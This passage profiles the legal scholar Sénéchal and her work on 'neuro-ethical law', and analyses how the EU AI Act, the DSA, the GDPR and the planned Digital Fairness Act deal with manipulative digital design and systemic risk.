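Sénéchal meanwhile moved closer to computer science. According to her biography in CPDP's *Consumers rights at the age of acceleration of digital innovation*, she was attached to SPIRALS, an Inria project team at Lille, from 2023 to 2025, and then became Inria's deputy scientific director for the humanities and social sciences. She remains a professor at Lille and a member of its law research centre, the CRDP. A seminar notice for March 2026 still lists her at SPIRALS, and also as deputy director of Lille's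 doctoral school in law, politics and management. The CPDP biography was written for a conference that May, so it is probably more current on her Inria post.

Her largest project of these years was a workshop series with Bernheim-Desvaux. Their programme, *Towards the Emergence of Neuro-ethical Law*, sets out eight workshops between September 2023 and June 2024, under the aegis of TEE. The speakers included a neurosurgeon, computer scientists, economists, regulators, and representatives of consumers and business. The two organisers saw a common concern in recent laws that algorithms and interfaces may lead people to act unconsciously, whether by design or not. Their examples included the DSA's rules on manipulative interfaces and mental health, and the AI Act's ban on certain subliminal techniques.

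The workshops led to a book, *Vers un droit neuro-éthique ?* ("Towards a neuro-ethical law?"), which combines work by lawyers and researchers from several other disciplines. Its introduction describes digital influence as "automated, personalized, scalable and inexpensive", in a passage quoted in *Mind and the Machine* by The Neurotech, a European university alliance. Unlike a salesperson, who can flatter one customer at a time, software can adapt its approach to millions of people and learn from each response. The Neurotech says the book proposes legal concepts for responsible innovation and doesn't treat neurotechnology simply as a threat.

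Whether Europe needs a new branch of law depends on what existing law already covers. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they seriously distort a person's decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An AI shopping assistant that nudges people into a slightly overpriced subscription would probably fall outside this ban, but it might still break the older EU rules on unfair commercial practices, which protect consumers' purchasing decisions without requiring significant harm.

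The think tank CFG sees larger gaps. It argues that most consumer AI falls outside the AI Act's high-risk categories and that the DSA does not directly address user experience design. It is right about the AI Act, but its claim about the DSA is too broad because article 25 prohibits manipulative design. That article, though, applies only to online platforms and does not cover practices already subject to the rules on unfair commercial practices or data protection.

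Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulation to business models that profit from users' attention and to companies' advantages in power and information, rather than centring their explanation on the brain. On this view, lawmakers could restrict harmful designs without first establishing how they affect the brain. The two approaches can support the same rules, and both groups have looked to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on unfair online practices. In February 2026, Szczepanski reported in *Digital Fairness Act* that the Commission intended to propose the law that autumn.

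### From consent to systemic risk

Sénéchal gave a broader account of these changes in the abstract for a talk announced for 26 March 2026 at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, published in ISJPS's *Données et infrastructures numériques*. She describes two shifts in digital law. In the first, between a 1995 EU data protection directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "consent" lost ground to a "balance of interests". In the second, she argues, the balance of interests is now giving way to "systemic risk" in the DSA and the AI Act, while consent remains weak. She links the first shift to "post-modern" thinking and the second to the beginnings of "non-modern" thinking, but she doesn't define either term there.

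Under a consent rule, the video app's operator may use someone's viewing history if that person agrees. Under a balance of interests, the operator may use it without agreement if its legitimate interests outweigh the person's interests and rights. Under a systemic-risk rule, the operator must consider how the app's ranking affects users as a group and society. Even if a million people each agree to the same feed, it may harm them in ways that none of them could have seen or prevented alone.

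Her account captures what is new in the DSA, but the older concepts have not simply declined. The GDPR still applies alongside both newer laws, so the app needs a legal basis for using personal data. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on its own interests to justify personalised advertising without users' consent. The ruling moved from balancing interests to requiring consent, the reverse of the first shift she describes. Balancing also remains part of the new rules, because article 35 of the DSA requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate and to take account of fundamental rights.

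"Systemic risk" also means different things in the two laws. Under the DSA it arises from how a very large service works and how people use it, while under the AI Act it comes from the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither version gives people the direct control that comes with refusing or withdrawing consent. Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation, but they would have to show that a breach of the company's duties caused their own loss.

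On 20 May 2026 Sénéchal moderated a panel on the same ideas at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. The questions included whether amendments to the GDPR should add rules on systemic risks to consumers, and whether the technical standards planned under the AI Act could be a model for fair design under the GDPR and the Digital Fairness Act. The programme presents these as questions for discussion, so they do not show her own position. The AI Act is an awkward model for now, because the Commission gave delays to the Act's standards as a reason for postponing its high-risk rules.
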